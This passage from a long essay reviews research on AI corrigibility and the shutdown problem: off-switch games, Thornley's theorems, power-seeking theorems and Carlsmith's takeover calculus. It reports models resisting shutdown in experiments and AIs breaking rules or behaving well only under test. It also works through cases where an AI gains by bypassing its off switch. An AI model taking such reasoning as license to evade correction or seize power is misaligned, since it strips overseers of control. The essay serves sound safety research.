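These results don't show how often real teams fail. Srinivasan and colleagues chose tasks where safety and business goals conflict, including software tasks on which earlier work had found a gap, and tested only Claude models. In *Worse Together*, the users were simulated, so nobody could step in when an order went wrong. The coordinator also sees every user's request, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of one decision maker from the benefit of having all the information. The models may have recognized some scenarios as tests.

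Real groups could do better or worse than laboratory ones. Anthropic expects agents outside the laboratory to act less alike, because they will have different backgrounds and run on different models. But Paliskara and colleagues note that systems that arise on their own may have no team lead or shared goal. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes a real attack in which agents used exploits that other agents had posted on a message board. Without those exploits, the agents might have failed.

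## Does an AI that accepts correction go on accepting it?

Checking an AI's work helps only if people can then correct the AI. Corrigibility is an AI's disposition to accept correction, modification or shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarizes the best-known definition, which Nate Soares and colleagues gave in 2015. By this definition, a corrigible AI tolerates or assists attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive its programmers, tends to repair broken safety measures, and preserves people's ability to correct it as it changes.

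The last requirement is that an AI that accepts correction today continues to accept it after learning more or modifying itself. Two arguments suggest that it will. One is that an AI unsure of what people want gains by letting them decide. The other is that a nearly aligned AI will want to correct its own remaining flaws. Both are invariance claims, and what varies is how much the AI later learns or changes.

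### Why an uncertain AI would let people decide

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied an AI that wants whatever is best for a person but doesn't know exactly what that is. It can switch itself off, act at once and bypass its off switch, or propose an action and wait for the person to allow it or press the switch.

Let U be the value of the action to the person, and let switching off be worth 0. On its own, the AI can get E[U], the average of U, by acting, or 0 by switching itself off. A person who knows U and never makes mistakes allows the action only when U is positive, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as both U and 0. The same must be true of the averages:

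E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Waiting is therefore never worse, and it is strictly better if the AI thinks the action could turn out either good or bad.

Now suppose that the person can make mistakes. An action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, so acting alone yields 2 on average. If the person makes the wrong decision with probability q, deferring yields

0.6·10·(1 − q) − 0.4·10·q = 6 − 10q.

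Deferring is better only if q, the person's chance of error, is below 0.4. If the AI then learns more and becomes 95 percent sure that the action is good, acting alone has an expected value of 9 and deferring has one of 9.5 − 10q, so the limit drops to 0.05. When the possible gain and loss are equal, as they are here, the AI defers only to someone who is wrong less often than the AI's own best guess.

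The omitted variable is how often the human errs relative to how uncertain the AI still is. In this example, someone who errs 10 percent of the time has control at the start but loses it once the AI is more than 90 percent sure, even though neither the AI's goal nor the person's reliability has changed.

An AI is sometimes right to ignore people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch. They also model people who make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In that model, someone who errs 5 percent of the time when the stakes are 10 errs about 43 percent of the time when the stakes are 1. An AI that is 60 percent sure its action is right would defer to this person when the stakes are 10 but not when they are 1.

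Developers can't solve the problem just by making the AI very unsure. As *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) points out, an AI that is too uncertain keeps asking and becomes too inefficient to be useful.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their game also assumes the AI can learn about U only from the person's decision. If the AI could disable the switch and then find out what the person wants in some other way, with a 5 percent error rate, it would get 5.5 in the first example, compared with 5 for deferring to someone who errs 10 percent of the time. The forum post *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* examines two more assumptions, that the game lasts one round and that asking doesn't reduce the payoff. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is the general framework behind the game.) In a longer game, shutdown also takes away the AI's chances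 to learn and act later. And if the time and attention spent on asking reduce the payoff by 1, an AI that is 95 percent sure won't ask even a person who never errs, because 9.5 − 1 is less than 9.

### When the AI has the wrong model of people

An uncertain AI can still fail to consider the right possibilities. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes a game in which an action is worth either 2 or −50 to a person, with equal probability, and the AI doesn't know which. A safe alternative is worth 1. In 10 percent of cases, a programming error flips a sign, so the AI believes the action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so it takes the action whatever the person says.

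The faulty AI causes a loss of 50 in 5 percent of all cases, an average loss of 2.5. Since nobody can gain more than 2 in this game, the average result is negative whatever the person does. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty AI expects to gain by ignoring it.

Carey then considers an AI with a built-in rule to obey the shutdown command. The person can now order the safe alternative and shut the AI down if it disobeys, which yields 0.9 on average. But a faulty AI will avoid the situation in which the command works if it can. A large reward for shutting down makes a working AI shut down as well. A reward equal to what the AI expects to lose by shutting down works if avoiding the command leaves the AI slightly worse off, but fails if avoiding it brings even a trivial benefit.

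Carey concludes that developers should aim for a small, simple shutdown module that has verifiable code and works even if the rest of the system has large errors. The AI must also have no incentive to remove or damage the module. Carey thinks such a design is feasible but doesn't supply one.

One reply, in *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile*, is that any method can fail if developers implement it wrongly, though some are more fragile than others. That is true, but an off switch is meant for cases where something else has already gone wrong, so the switch shouldn't depend on the AI having the right model of people.

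Smitha Milli and colleagues proposed a more specific remedy in 2017, in which the AI obeys for a while and checks whether its model predicts the person's choices. If the predictions are poor, it defers from then on. Carey objects that the same error that makes the AI fail can also defeat the check. If the AI's model represents a good action and a bad one as the same action, its predictions will look perfect while the AI keeps choosing the bad one.

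The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes a debate over whether this behavior is desirable, as Milli and colleagues argue, or a flaw, as Carey argues. If the AI's model is right, disobeying a mistaken order helps the person who gave it. But someone who sees an AI ignore an order may be unable to tell whether its model is right.

*Human Control* (2023), which Carey wrote with Tom Everitt, gives four conditions that together ensure a value-learning AI shuts down when it should. Two of the conditions are that the person never requests shutdown unnecessarily and that the AI knows what the person has observed. Both are hard to guarantee for a powerful AI in a complicated environment.

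### When each side knows something the other doesn't

Even a perfectly rational person may lack information that the AI has. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an AI that has a program for deleting a user's files. The user knows which version of the operating system the computer runs, and the AI knows which version the program was written for. All four combinations are equally likely. The table shows what running the program is worth in each case, and not running it is worth 0.

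| Operating system | Program for old version | Program for new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the AI always asks, the user should refuse on the old system, where running the program yields −1 on average, and agree on the new one, where it yields +2. The average result is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. But if the AI runs the old-version program without asking and asks only about the other program, the average is (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The user therefore does best when the AI sometimes bypasses the off switch, even though both want the same thing and the user makes no errors of judgment.

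Garber and colleagues prove that the AI can always defer without loss if the person knows everything it knows, and never needs to defer if it knows everything the person knows. Between these extremes, giving the person more information can, counterintuitively, make the AI defer less. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, if the user sees only the first digit of the version number, the AI asks every time. If the user sees the whole number, the best policy is for the AI to run one kind of program without asking. The extra information still makes the user better off, raising the average result from 1 to 4/3.

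Communication helps if there is enough of it. In the first example, an AI that tells the user which program it has can ask every time and average 2, better than either earlier policy. But Garber and colleagues also show that an AI can defer less when it is allowed to send more messages, if they are still too few to share everything it knows.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi gives the AI five separate goals in strict order of priority: deferring to people, preserving their access to the off switch, telling the truth, having little impact, and doing its task. No amount of success at the task can outweigh deference. Nayebi proves that such an AI is corrigible in the partially observable off-switch game. Because its deference doesn't rely on uncertainty, it doesn't fade as the AI becomes more certain, but developers first have to get the priorities into the AI.

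### Would a nearly aligned AI fix its own flaws?

The second argument for lasting corrigibility compares alignment to a basin. A ball that starts anywhere inside a basin rolls to the bottom, and an AI that starts close enough to alignment might likewise correct itself until it is fully aligned. If so, developers wouldn't need to get everything right the first time.

Paul Christiano made an argument of this kind about corrigibility. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarizes it as the claim that training that rewards deference and penalizes avoiding shutdown plausibly makes corrigibility a stable attractor, meaning that the AI tends to return to it after small disturbances.

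The forum post *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment* extends the idea to alignment as a whole. It argues that a sufficiently capable AI with good intentions would work out that its values may be wrong and that it should learn better ones from people. The post lists three core requirements:

- The AI is willing to change its goals, and to keep changing them while they are still flawed. It can't use its current goals to judge the change, because they will always favor staying as they are.
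- It understands that people want it to be aligned, and cares about that.
- Its changes add up to progress, and none of them takes it out of the basin. This is a large research project, so the AI and the people working with it must be capable enough to do it.

An invented model shows how these requirements interact. Let d measure how flawed an AI's values are, from 0 for none to 100 for the worst possible. In each round, the AI recognizes and removes a share of its flaws equal to 0.5·(1 − d/100). The share shrinks as d grows, because an AI with worse values is worse at recognizing flaws as flaws. Meanwhile, further training and new situations add g points of drift. The change in each round is

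g − 0.5·d·(1 − d/100).

| Drift per round (g) | The AI improves or stays stable if it starts below | Where it settles |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 |
| 4.5 | 90 | 10 |
| 8 | 80 | 20 |
| 10.5 | 70 | 30 |
| More than 12.5 | No starting point is safe | It keeps getting worse |

With a drift of 8, an AI that starts at 75 improves to 20, and one that starts at 85 gets steadily worse. How close is "close enough" therefore depends on the drift, and the AI doesn't become fully aligned unless drift stops. The basin also depends on recognition. If the 0.5 in the formula falls to 0.3, the AI can never remove more than 7.5 points per round, so a drift of 8 eliminates the basin.

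The real sizes of these quantities are unknown. Recognition may be a problem, because flawed values don't produce failed predictions the way flawed beliefs do.

The post answers that the AI should see itself as something people built for a purpose, and so adopt the purpose they intended. But an AI can know its purpose without caring about it. The post recognizes that a model trained on human writing may think like a person and act out of self-interest, and recommends teaching it otherwise. The argument therefore applies to an AI that already cares a good deal about what people want, and developers would have to establish that independently.

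### Which assumptions make shutdown hard?

Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, asks what would make an AI resist correction. The problem is to design an AI that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the button press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. Thornley proves three theorems about why this is hard.

The first theorem shows that an AI that prefers the button to stay unpressed will try to prevent it from being pressed, and one that prefers the opposite will try to get it pressed. The main assumptions are that the AI thinks at least one step ahead, has consistent preferences, favors a higher chance of the outcomes it prefers, and neither likes nor dislikes tampering with the button for its own sake.

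The second theorem suggests that a useful AI will usually have a preference about the button. It assumes that the AI's preferences are complete, meaning that for any two outcomes, it either prefers one or finds them equally good. Suppose an AI can have a short or long run, make 0 to 5 discoveries in it, and prefers more discoveries among runs of the same length. Each short run can then be equally as good as at most one long run. So at most 6 of the 36 pairs of a short and a long run are ties, and in at least 30 the AI prefers one run to the other.

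The third theorem concerns patience. Suppose an AI would rather make 101 discoveries in the next step than 50 in this one, and considers a step without discoveries no better than being off. It will then give up 50 discoveries now to prevent a shutdown before the next step. More patient AIs are generally more useful, but they will also give up more to control the button.

The most obvious objection is to the assumption that the AI is indifferent to tampering, since developers could train it to dislike tampering. Thornley doubts that this would be enough, because training might make the AI averse only to the tricks it covered, such as blocking the button, and not to others, such as building a decoy button or talking people out of pressing the real one. The aversion might also be too weak to stop the AI from taking an unusually attractive opportunity to tamper.

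Thorstad objects that the first theorem describes an AI that nobody has yet asked to shut down. A dog may prefer to eat something disgusting and still drop it when told to. A request to shut down is also evidence that continuing would be harmful, and an AI that cares about people's wishes won't be indifferent between obeying and disobeying them. The conclusion that AIs would resist shutdown even when their actions threatened a catastrophe requires assuming that they badly misunderstand what people want or hardly care about it.

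This is a fair criticism of using the theorems alone to predict catastrophe. But the point about evidence uses the same reasoning as the off-switch game, so it holds only while the AI is unsure enough and trusts the person's judgment. The point about caring assumes the kind of general, strong disposition that Thornley says nobody knows how to verify.

Experiments show that the wording of a request can greatly affect whether a model resists shutdown. Thorstad describes a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which 13 models worked through math problems and learned partway that requesting another problem would shut them down. Three of them, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted in 88 to 95 percent of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced this to 2 percent for o3 and 0 percent for GPT-5, but only to 72 percent for Grok 4. In a follow-up by researchers at Google DeepMind, telling three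 models exactly how to let the shutdown happen eliminated the resistance.

Thorstad notes that Schlatter and colleagues tested a single task in which continuing did no serious harm. *ShutdownMod* (2026) makes broader tests possible by turning recorded runs of AI agents into shutdown tests.

### An AI with no preference about when it stops

Thornley's own proposal is to give up completeness. *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley 2025) suggests training AIs to have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an AI chooses at random between a short run and a long one, however good or bad either is. People's preferences have smaller gaps of this kind. Someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint ice cream, or between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, yet prefer mint with chips to plain mint.

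Thornley doesn't expect such an AI to choose at random whether to resist shutdown. In practice, neither resisting nor allowing shutdown guarantees a particular length, and each only changes the odds. Given some further assumptions, the AI will never pay a cost just to change those odds. Thornley's example is an AI that cares only about paperclips and can give up one paperclip to make an early shutdown less likely:

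| Choice | Paperclips if shutdown is early | Paperclips if shutdown is late | Chance that shutdown is late | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 | 3 | 10% | 1.2 |
| Resist shutdown | 0 | 2 | 90% | 1.8 |

An AI that maximizes its average payoff resists shutdown. Thornley's AI compares the options separately for each length of time it might run, and allowing shutdown is better for both lengths. This works even though the AI has the wrong goal, so developers don't need to solve alignment first.

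The result depends on resistance setting back the AI's other goals. It can fail if an AI happens to build its paperclip factory on top of the off switch, because then the most productive action also blocks shutdown. It can also fail if surviving an attempt to resist would be evidence that the AI is powerful enough to make many more paperclips. Thornley thinks resistance in such cases would be accidental or feeble, and recommends having several ways to shut the AI down.

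An AI with these preferences might not keep them. Because the preferences have gaps, it might exchange a long run for a short one, then exchange that for a slightly worse long run, and end up with less than it started with. It might fill in the gaps to prevent this, and the second theorem would then apply again. Thornley replies that the AI can instead make a plan and stick to it, refusing the last exchange. Some philosophers consider this irrational, but Thornley's argument requires only that developers can train an AI to do it.

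The AI might also build other AIs that do resist shutdown. Thornley argues that exact copies would inherit its preferences, and that creating a different kind of AI would require a training process that people could watch for. The second argument is weaker if AI systems routinely train other models as part of their work.

In *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) tested a training method that reduces an AI's reward when it keeps choosing runs of the same length. They used it on language models and on simple agents that collect coins in a grid. According to Thorstad, the grid agents learned to vary the length of their runs almost perfectly while collecting nearly as many coins as possible for each length.

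Thorstad objects that an agent can get full marks on this measure of usefulness while collecting fewer coins than it could. Suppose a short run offers 1 coin and a long one offers 100. An agent that picks each length half the time collects 50.5 coins on average, but gets full marks because it collects as many coins as possible for whichever length it picks. The loss has no upper limit, since the long run could offer any number of coins.

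Thornley points out that these AIs can still invest, for example by giving up $1 now to gain $3 later if they are still running. But they won't spend anything just to keep running, even when their users would want them to. If running out of power counts as shutdown, a delivery robot of this kind would have no reason of its own to recharge before a long trip.

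## Do the arguments for danger hold whatever goal an AI has?

The worry that an AI will resist correction is part of a wider argument that almost any goal would lead a capable AI to seek power. Alarming invariance claims like this one need the same scrutiny as reassuring ones, because a false alarm can also lead to bad decisions.

The argument combines two theses that the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in 2012. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. The instrumental convergence thesis is that some things are useful for so many final goals, in so many situations, that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Steve Omohundro had made a similar argument in 2008. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) lists the usual examples as survival,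 keeping one's final goals unchanged, and gaining resources, information and intelligence. An AI that wants to make paperclips can't make any once someone has destroyed it, and it will probably make fewer if someone changes its goal.

### What is possible and what is likely

There is a good case for orthogonality. A chess program that searches for the best move will search just as well for the worst one if a programmer reverses a sign. More generally, an agent can know how to bring something about without wanting it.

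Orthogonality concerns only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, not how likely each one is. A loaded die can land on any face, even if it nearly always lands on six. Developers train an AI, test it and train it again, and this process makes some goals much more likely than others. The argument from orthogonality to danger omits how training selects goals.

Tarsney states that the argument from instrumental convergence to a risk of catastrophe needs two more assumptions. The first is that developers can't be very confident, before they deploy an AI, that they have trained out its tendency to seek power. The second is that a superhuman AI with this tendency would be catastrophic.

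### Counting goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, turned part of the argument into mathematics. They study an agent that moves between states and earns a reward in each. They assume that it acts optimally, so it always earns as much as it can. The power of a state s is

power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ)·E[V(s) − R(s)],

where R(s) is the reward in that state, V(s) is the most the agent can earn from there onward, and γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight it gives to later rewards. E is an average over the reward functions that the agent might have. Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. Shutdown then has a power of 0.5, because the agent has to accept whatever reward it carries. A state that leads to a choice of three permanent outcomes has a power of 0.75, the average of the best of three random numbers.

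A symmetry argument shows why keeping options open serves most goals. Suppose an AI cares only about the final outcome, and one action leads to shutdown while another leaves three outcomes open.

1. There are 24 ways to rank the four outcomes.
2. Each outcome comes first in six of them.
3. The AI chooses shutdown only if shutdown comes first, so six rankings favor the first action and 18 favor the second.

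If every ranking is equally likely, three quarters of goals favor avoiding shutdown. If avoiding shutdown left 99 outcomes open, 99 percent of goals would favor it.

Now suppose that training has a 0.9 probability of producing an AI that ranks shutdown above every other outcome. Then only one tenth of the resulting AIs avoid shutdown, whether the other action leads to three outcomes or to 99.

The theorem is true in both cases because it concerns all the versions of a goal that can be made by swapping rewards between states. The goal can be any reward function or any probability distribution over reward functions. If the options after one action include a copy of the options after another, at least as many versions favor the action with more options as favor the other. In the example, there are four possible kinds of training, and each gives a different outcome the highest reward with probability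 0.9. Three of these produce AIs that usually avoid shutdown, but the developers use only one kind, and they choose it deliberately.

Turner and colleagues point out that their measure of power depends on the distribution of goals. For example, if the agent earns a reward only for being shut down, shutdown is the most powerful state. They also leave extending the theory from optimal behavior to systems people actually train for future work.

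### AIs that don't act optimally

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) dropped the assumption of optimal behavior. In one example, from the video game Pac-Man, the player can go left and die to a ghost, or go right and reach a cherry or an apple. For every set of preferences that ranks death first, swapping the values of death and the cherry gives a set that favors going right, and so does swapping death and the apple. So at least twice as many sets of preferences favor survival as favor death.

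The argument depends on being able to redirect the AI's choice by changing its settings. A decision procedure is retargetable if, for every setting that makes it choose from the smaller group of outcomes, a swap produces a setting that makes it choose from the larger group. If there are n such swaps and they always produce different settings, at least n times as many settings make it choose from the larger group as from the smaller one.

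This covers many procedures besides finding the best option. Suppose an AI in the four-outcome example values the outcomes at 10, 5, 2 and 0, in some order, and picks at random among the two worth at least 5. Shutdown is one of those two in half of the possible orders, and the AI then picks it half the time. Averaged over all the orders, the AI is still shut down only a quarter of the time.

However, Turner and Tadepalli also describe a procedure that always goes left to the ghost, whatever its settings, so the result doesn't apply to it.

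"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" speculates that as training methods become more useful, they will also become more retargetable, meaning easier to point at different goals. That seems reasonable, because people want AI systems that can do many different tasks. But a more retargetable method may also be easier to point at a safe goal. Counting the dangerous settings doesn't tell us how often developers will choose one by mistake.

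### From wanting some power to taking over

An AI that avoids shutdown won't necessarily try to take over the world. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) notes that Bostrom's definition moves from what would help an agent to what the agent will do. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. An argument that AIs will cause a catastrophe has to show that they will want enough power to disempower humanity permanently, and that nothing else they value will hold them back. Svarc raises a similar objection in *Defending Alignment*. A father needs some power to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that he should always seek more.

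Turner and colleagues conjecture that optimal agents that care enough about the future would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad replies that their theorems don't establish this, because having more power in their sense only means being better able to achieve one's goals, which could include saving the whales.

He also shows how easily the count of goals can change. If shutdown is replaced with a big enough "Dreamland", a network of states where an AI does harmless things such as counting sheep and can never leave, the same theorem implies that most goals favor going there. Similarly, splitting shutdown in the four-outcome example into ten versions, with the AI counting a different number of sheep before it stops in each, gives 13 outcomes. If all rankings are equally likely, 77 percent of goals then favor the action that leads to shutdown.

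If any sensible AI would regard the ten versions as practically the same, then the number of outcomes doesn't determine how likely an AI is to choose them. The original argument has the same problem, because it also depends on counting outcomes.

Thorstad also gives a human example, in which someone who could help an old lady across the street could instead rob, blackmail or murder her. Three of these four options are crimes, but this doesn't give a decent person a 75 percent chance of committing one. Thorstad's earlier paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), calls the problem designer neutrality. The theorems assume almost nothing about how designers choose an AI's goals, so they don't show what will happen when designers use their judgment.

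#### An AI that cares about people

The 2024 paper also examines a model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares that covers AIs with some concern for people. The AI divides its resources among regions of the universe, and people live in one of them. If the AI would lose at most 5 units of value by stripping that region and gain 8 by using the resources elsewhere, it will take them. If its designers make it care enough about people that it would lose 20, it will leave the region alone.

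Thorstad objects that designers would naturally give the region where people live a high weight. But an AI that could gain 30 units of value elsewhere would still strip the region at a loss of 20, so a fixed weight may no longer protect the region as the AI's potential gains grow. Thorstad suggests several remedies, such as limiting how much value the AI can assign to any outcome or having it ignore actions that people would probably judge morally catastrophic.

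Thorstad's evidence that AIs will have decent values is thinner than his criticism of the theorems. He asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only goal was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, then asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. It refused, for sensible moral reasons. But a model that gives the right answer in conversation may still act differently. In the tests by Li and colleagues, AI agents often broke rules to reach a target and later identified their own actions as unethical. Thorstad's arguments are mainly negative, as Tarsney says of his earlier paper. They show that the claim that AIs will seek power lacks support, but they aren't evidence that AIs won't.

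### When the goal decides what counts as power

Tarsney thinks the convergence thesis is partly right. He imagines an AI that cares about something but whose goals are random, with no outcome more likely to be favored than any other. If one choice lets the AI do everything a second choice does and more, the AI is more likely to take the first. Survival is roughly such a choice, because an AI that survives can still do nothing, which is all it could do if it were shut down.

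Most real choices give up some options to gain others, however. Suppose there are four possible outcomes, and an AI can either rule one of them out, leaving the others with a probability of 1/3 each, or raise the probability of one to 1/2, leaving the others with 1/6 each. If a good outcome is worth 1 and a bad one 0, the AI can expect:

| The AI's goals | Rule out one outcome | Favor one outcome |
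|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes are good | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome is good | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An AI that is easy to please mainly wants to avoid the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please wants to promote the best. So nobody can tell which of two choices gives an AI more useful power without knowing something about its goals. Tarsney proves more generally that no measure of power can both rank every possible pair of situations and reliably predict which one an AI with random goals is more likely to choose.

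The thesis is much more informative if an AI has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Such power would help an AI achieve nearly any goal. Even then, an AI might not seek it if its prospects were already very good or if seeking it would mean giving up a great deal. The thesis may predict little in a world where many powerful agents keep one another in check.

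An agent can also seek power without taking it away from others. In Tarsney's example, a group of friends ordering pizza are all so obliging that any of them could choose the toppings. But when agents want different things and won't defer to one another, one agent's power comes at least partly at the expense of another's.

### Does the danger lie in the plans?

In 2023, Rob Bensinger argued that the danger comes from extremely ambitious tasks themselves, whatever the AI's motives. He imagined choosing a plan, rather than a goal, at random from all those that would achieve such a task, for example running a human brain as a fast computer program, with weights based on each plan's length. He expects that carrying out the chosen plan would very probably kill everyone.

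Turner disagrees because the AI determines which plan it chooses, even though the world determines which plans would work and how hard it is to find a safe one. Supposing that the AI picks at random by length already assumes something about how it chooses. He concludes that every argument of this kind, including the ones based on his own theorems, needs assumptions about the AI's psychology, by which he means everything that affects how it decides what to do next.

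Each side of this dispute is partly right, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 1,000 plans would achieve an AI's goal and 990 of them are dangerous. The AI considers them in random order and carries out the first that passes its own safety check, which accepts every safe plan but also some dangerous ones.

| Dangerous plans that pass the check | Chance that the AI carries out a dangerous plan |
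|---|---|
| 100% | 99% |
| 10% | 91% |
| 1% | 50% |
| 0.1% | 9% |

The first row is Bensinger's case, in which the AI doesn't care whether a plan is safe. In the last row, the plans are the same but the AI is usually safe. Bensinger is still right that the task matters. A check that lets through only 1 percent of dangerous plans would work very well if most plans were safe, but here it fails half the time. If none of the plans that work are safe, a careful AI has to give up the task. An AI that cares more about success than safety won't give it up, so the argument still depends on what training taught the AI to care about.

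### Do most goals that fit the training data turn out badly?

Another argument is meant to fill this gap by counting the goals that training could produce. Developers can observe an AI in only a limited number of situations. Many different goals would lead to good behavior in all of them, and most of those goals would lead to bad behavior somewhere else. The argument's conclusion is that the AI has probably learned one of the goals that lead to bad behavior.

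An AI can learn a goal that its trainers did not intend. Thorstad describes an agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys. It also learned to value collecting keys, and when there were plenty of keys around, it collected them and ignored the chests. Thorstad thinks such mistakes become less likely as AIs become more capable and train in more varied situations.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected in 2024 that counting goals proves nothing without a justified measure, meaning a reason to give each goal the probability that the count assumes. Counting this way would also predict that neural networks can't learn from examples. Suppose a network must answer 20 yes-or-no questions and sees the answers to ten during training. There are 1,024 ways to answer the other ten, and only one is entirely correct. If every way were equally likely, the network would do no better on those questions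 than flipping a coin. Real networks often do far better, so the possible answers evidently aren't equally likely after training.

A defender of the counting argument can choose a better measure. For instance, training might favor goals that are simple to represent. Suppose each goal has a weight of 2^(−k), where k is the length of its description in bits. Suppose also that the one good goal takes 20 bits and that 1,000 bad goals fit the training data equally well.

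| Length of each bad goal | Probability of the good goal |
|---|---|
| 25 bits | 3% |
| 30 bits | 51% |
| 35 bits | 97% |

If all 1,001 goals were equally likely, the good one would have a probability of 0.1 percent. Under the simplicity measure, its probability depends on how much simpler it is than the bad ones, and no one knows how to measure that for a real model. The defender's argument is better than before, but it now needs evidence about training, which the number of bad goals alone can't provide.

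Another reply is that success on ordinary tasks is little evidence about an AI that behaves well because it knows people are testing it. An image classifier doesn't deliberately pass its tests in order to misbehave later. This does limit the comparison with ordinary learning. But describing a way training could go wrong doesn't make the original count a better guide to how often it will.

### Do alien motives always lead to catastrophe?

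Suppose that training does give AIs very strange goals. Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, argues that AIs with alien motivations can still follow instructions safely on the inputs that matter. Carlsmith, who was about to start a job at Anthropic, was responding to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Carlsmith summarizes their argument roughly as follows:

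1. Current methods will produce AIs with a tangle of strange drives that happened to earn high rewards in training.
2. What such an AI wants most is a world that people would consider almost worthless.
3. A superintelligent AI will be able to take over the world and get what it wants most.

Carlsmith finds the first step plausible but uncertain. AIs learn human concepts such as honesty early in training, whereas evolution could not directly give people the goal of spreading their genes, because they had no such concept. He also accepts that pursuing slightly wrong long-term goals to the extreme would ruin the world. But he argues that developers need an AI that follows instructions and refuses opportunities to seize power, which it can do without sharing people's long-term goals, rather than one they could trust to pursue its goals to the extreme.

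According to Carlsmith, whether an AI tries to take over depends on how much it wants the power, how satisfied it is with its other options, how much it fears failure, and how averse it is to the act itself. In simplified form, it tries if

p·G > (1 − p)·L + A,

where p is its chance of success, G is what it would gain compared with its best permitted option, L is what it would lose by failing, and A is its aversion to the act.

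Suppose the gain from success, G, is 1 and the loss from failure, L, is 10. With a 90 percent chance of success, the expected gain is 0.9 and the expected loss is 1, so the AI won't try even if it has no aversion. With a 99 percent chance, the expected gain is 0.99 and the expected loss is 0.1, so it takes an aversion of at least 0.89 to stop the AI. The AI has the same motives in both cases but different capabilities and opportunities.

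Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI with many drives will probably have at least one that it can never fully satisfy, so it will always want more resources. Carlsmith replies that this gives the AI a reason to take over, but that other considerations may outweigh it unless taking over has almost no downside for the AI. He therefore has more hope for AIs of intermediate capability, whose opportunities people can still restrict. If those AIs follow instructions about as reliably as the chatbots of late 2025, he thinks they could do much of the research needed to make later systems safe.

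#### How exact do an AI's motives have to be?

Carlsmith also questions whether small errors in an AI's motives matter as much as Yudkowsky and Soares suppose. He imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", which matches honesty in training but differs from it in some other cases. If honesty would have stopped the AI from seizing power, schmonesty may well do the same, because the two only have to agree in the dangerous situations the AI actually meets. Image classifiers likewise recognize most new pictures of cats correctly, even though they misclassify some altered images that would never fool a person.

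Thornley doubted that an aversion to tampering would cover every way of avoiding shutdown, and an aversion to lying has the same weakness. A highly capable AI might find a way to take over without lying, and A in the formula would then be zero. Carlsmith adds that this part of the argument doesn't depend on alien goals. An AI with perfect long-term values might also take over to make the future better.

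Developers would also have to test AIs where the AIs can't do serious harm, then rely on them where they can. Carlsmith thinks this could be hard, especially if an AI behaves well in tests in order to gain power later. But he faults Yudkowsky and Soares for mainly showing that an AI won't behave perfectly in every situation, rather than that it will behave catastrophically in the situations it meets. As of November 2025, he had seen no especially worrying case of an AI going rogue in pursuit of a truly alien goal. Models that deceived people or resisted shutdown were mostly pursuing goals people could understand, such as completing a task.

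Carlsmith still considers it extremely dangerous to rely on superintelligent AIs with alien drives to turn down power. He wants people to use less capable AIs to find an alternative before anyone has to take that risk.

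## How can the omitted variable be found?

Researchers sometimes come across omitted variables by accident. Plaut, for example, had to work out why safety training had lasted better in his experiment than in earlier ones. A more deliberate search has five steps:

1. Write out the claim in full, with its "for every" and the range over which someone has shown it. "AI critics help weaker judges" is hard to question. "For every judge weaker than the critic, the critic improves its verdicts, as shown on problems with definite answers and with critics that weren't trying to mislead" makes two possible gaps obvious.
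2. List what was the same in every supporting experiment, because experiments contain no information about the effect of something that never changed. Some constants are easy to overlook because the measurement depends on them. To count a judge's mistakes, for example, researchers need questions whose answers they know.
3. Read the premises of any proof. A theorem has to state them, so this is often the quickest way to find a variable. Kwa and colleagues' result that a weaker penalty improves true value requires light-tailed errors that are independent of true value. Informal arguments have premises too. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) points out that every argument from a model's alignment assumes that the alignment will last throughout deployment, and that nobody will undo it by fine-tuning.
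4. Ask what else changes when the varied factor changes. An experiment can isolate one factor correctly and still mislead, because in real use several factors change together. More capable models usually get harder tasks, produce more work and act more independently. When the varied factor is capability, Garrabrant's three kinds of robustness are a useful prompt.
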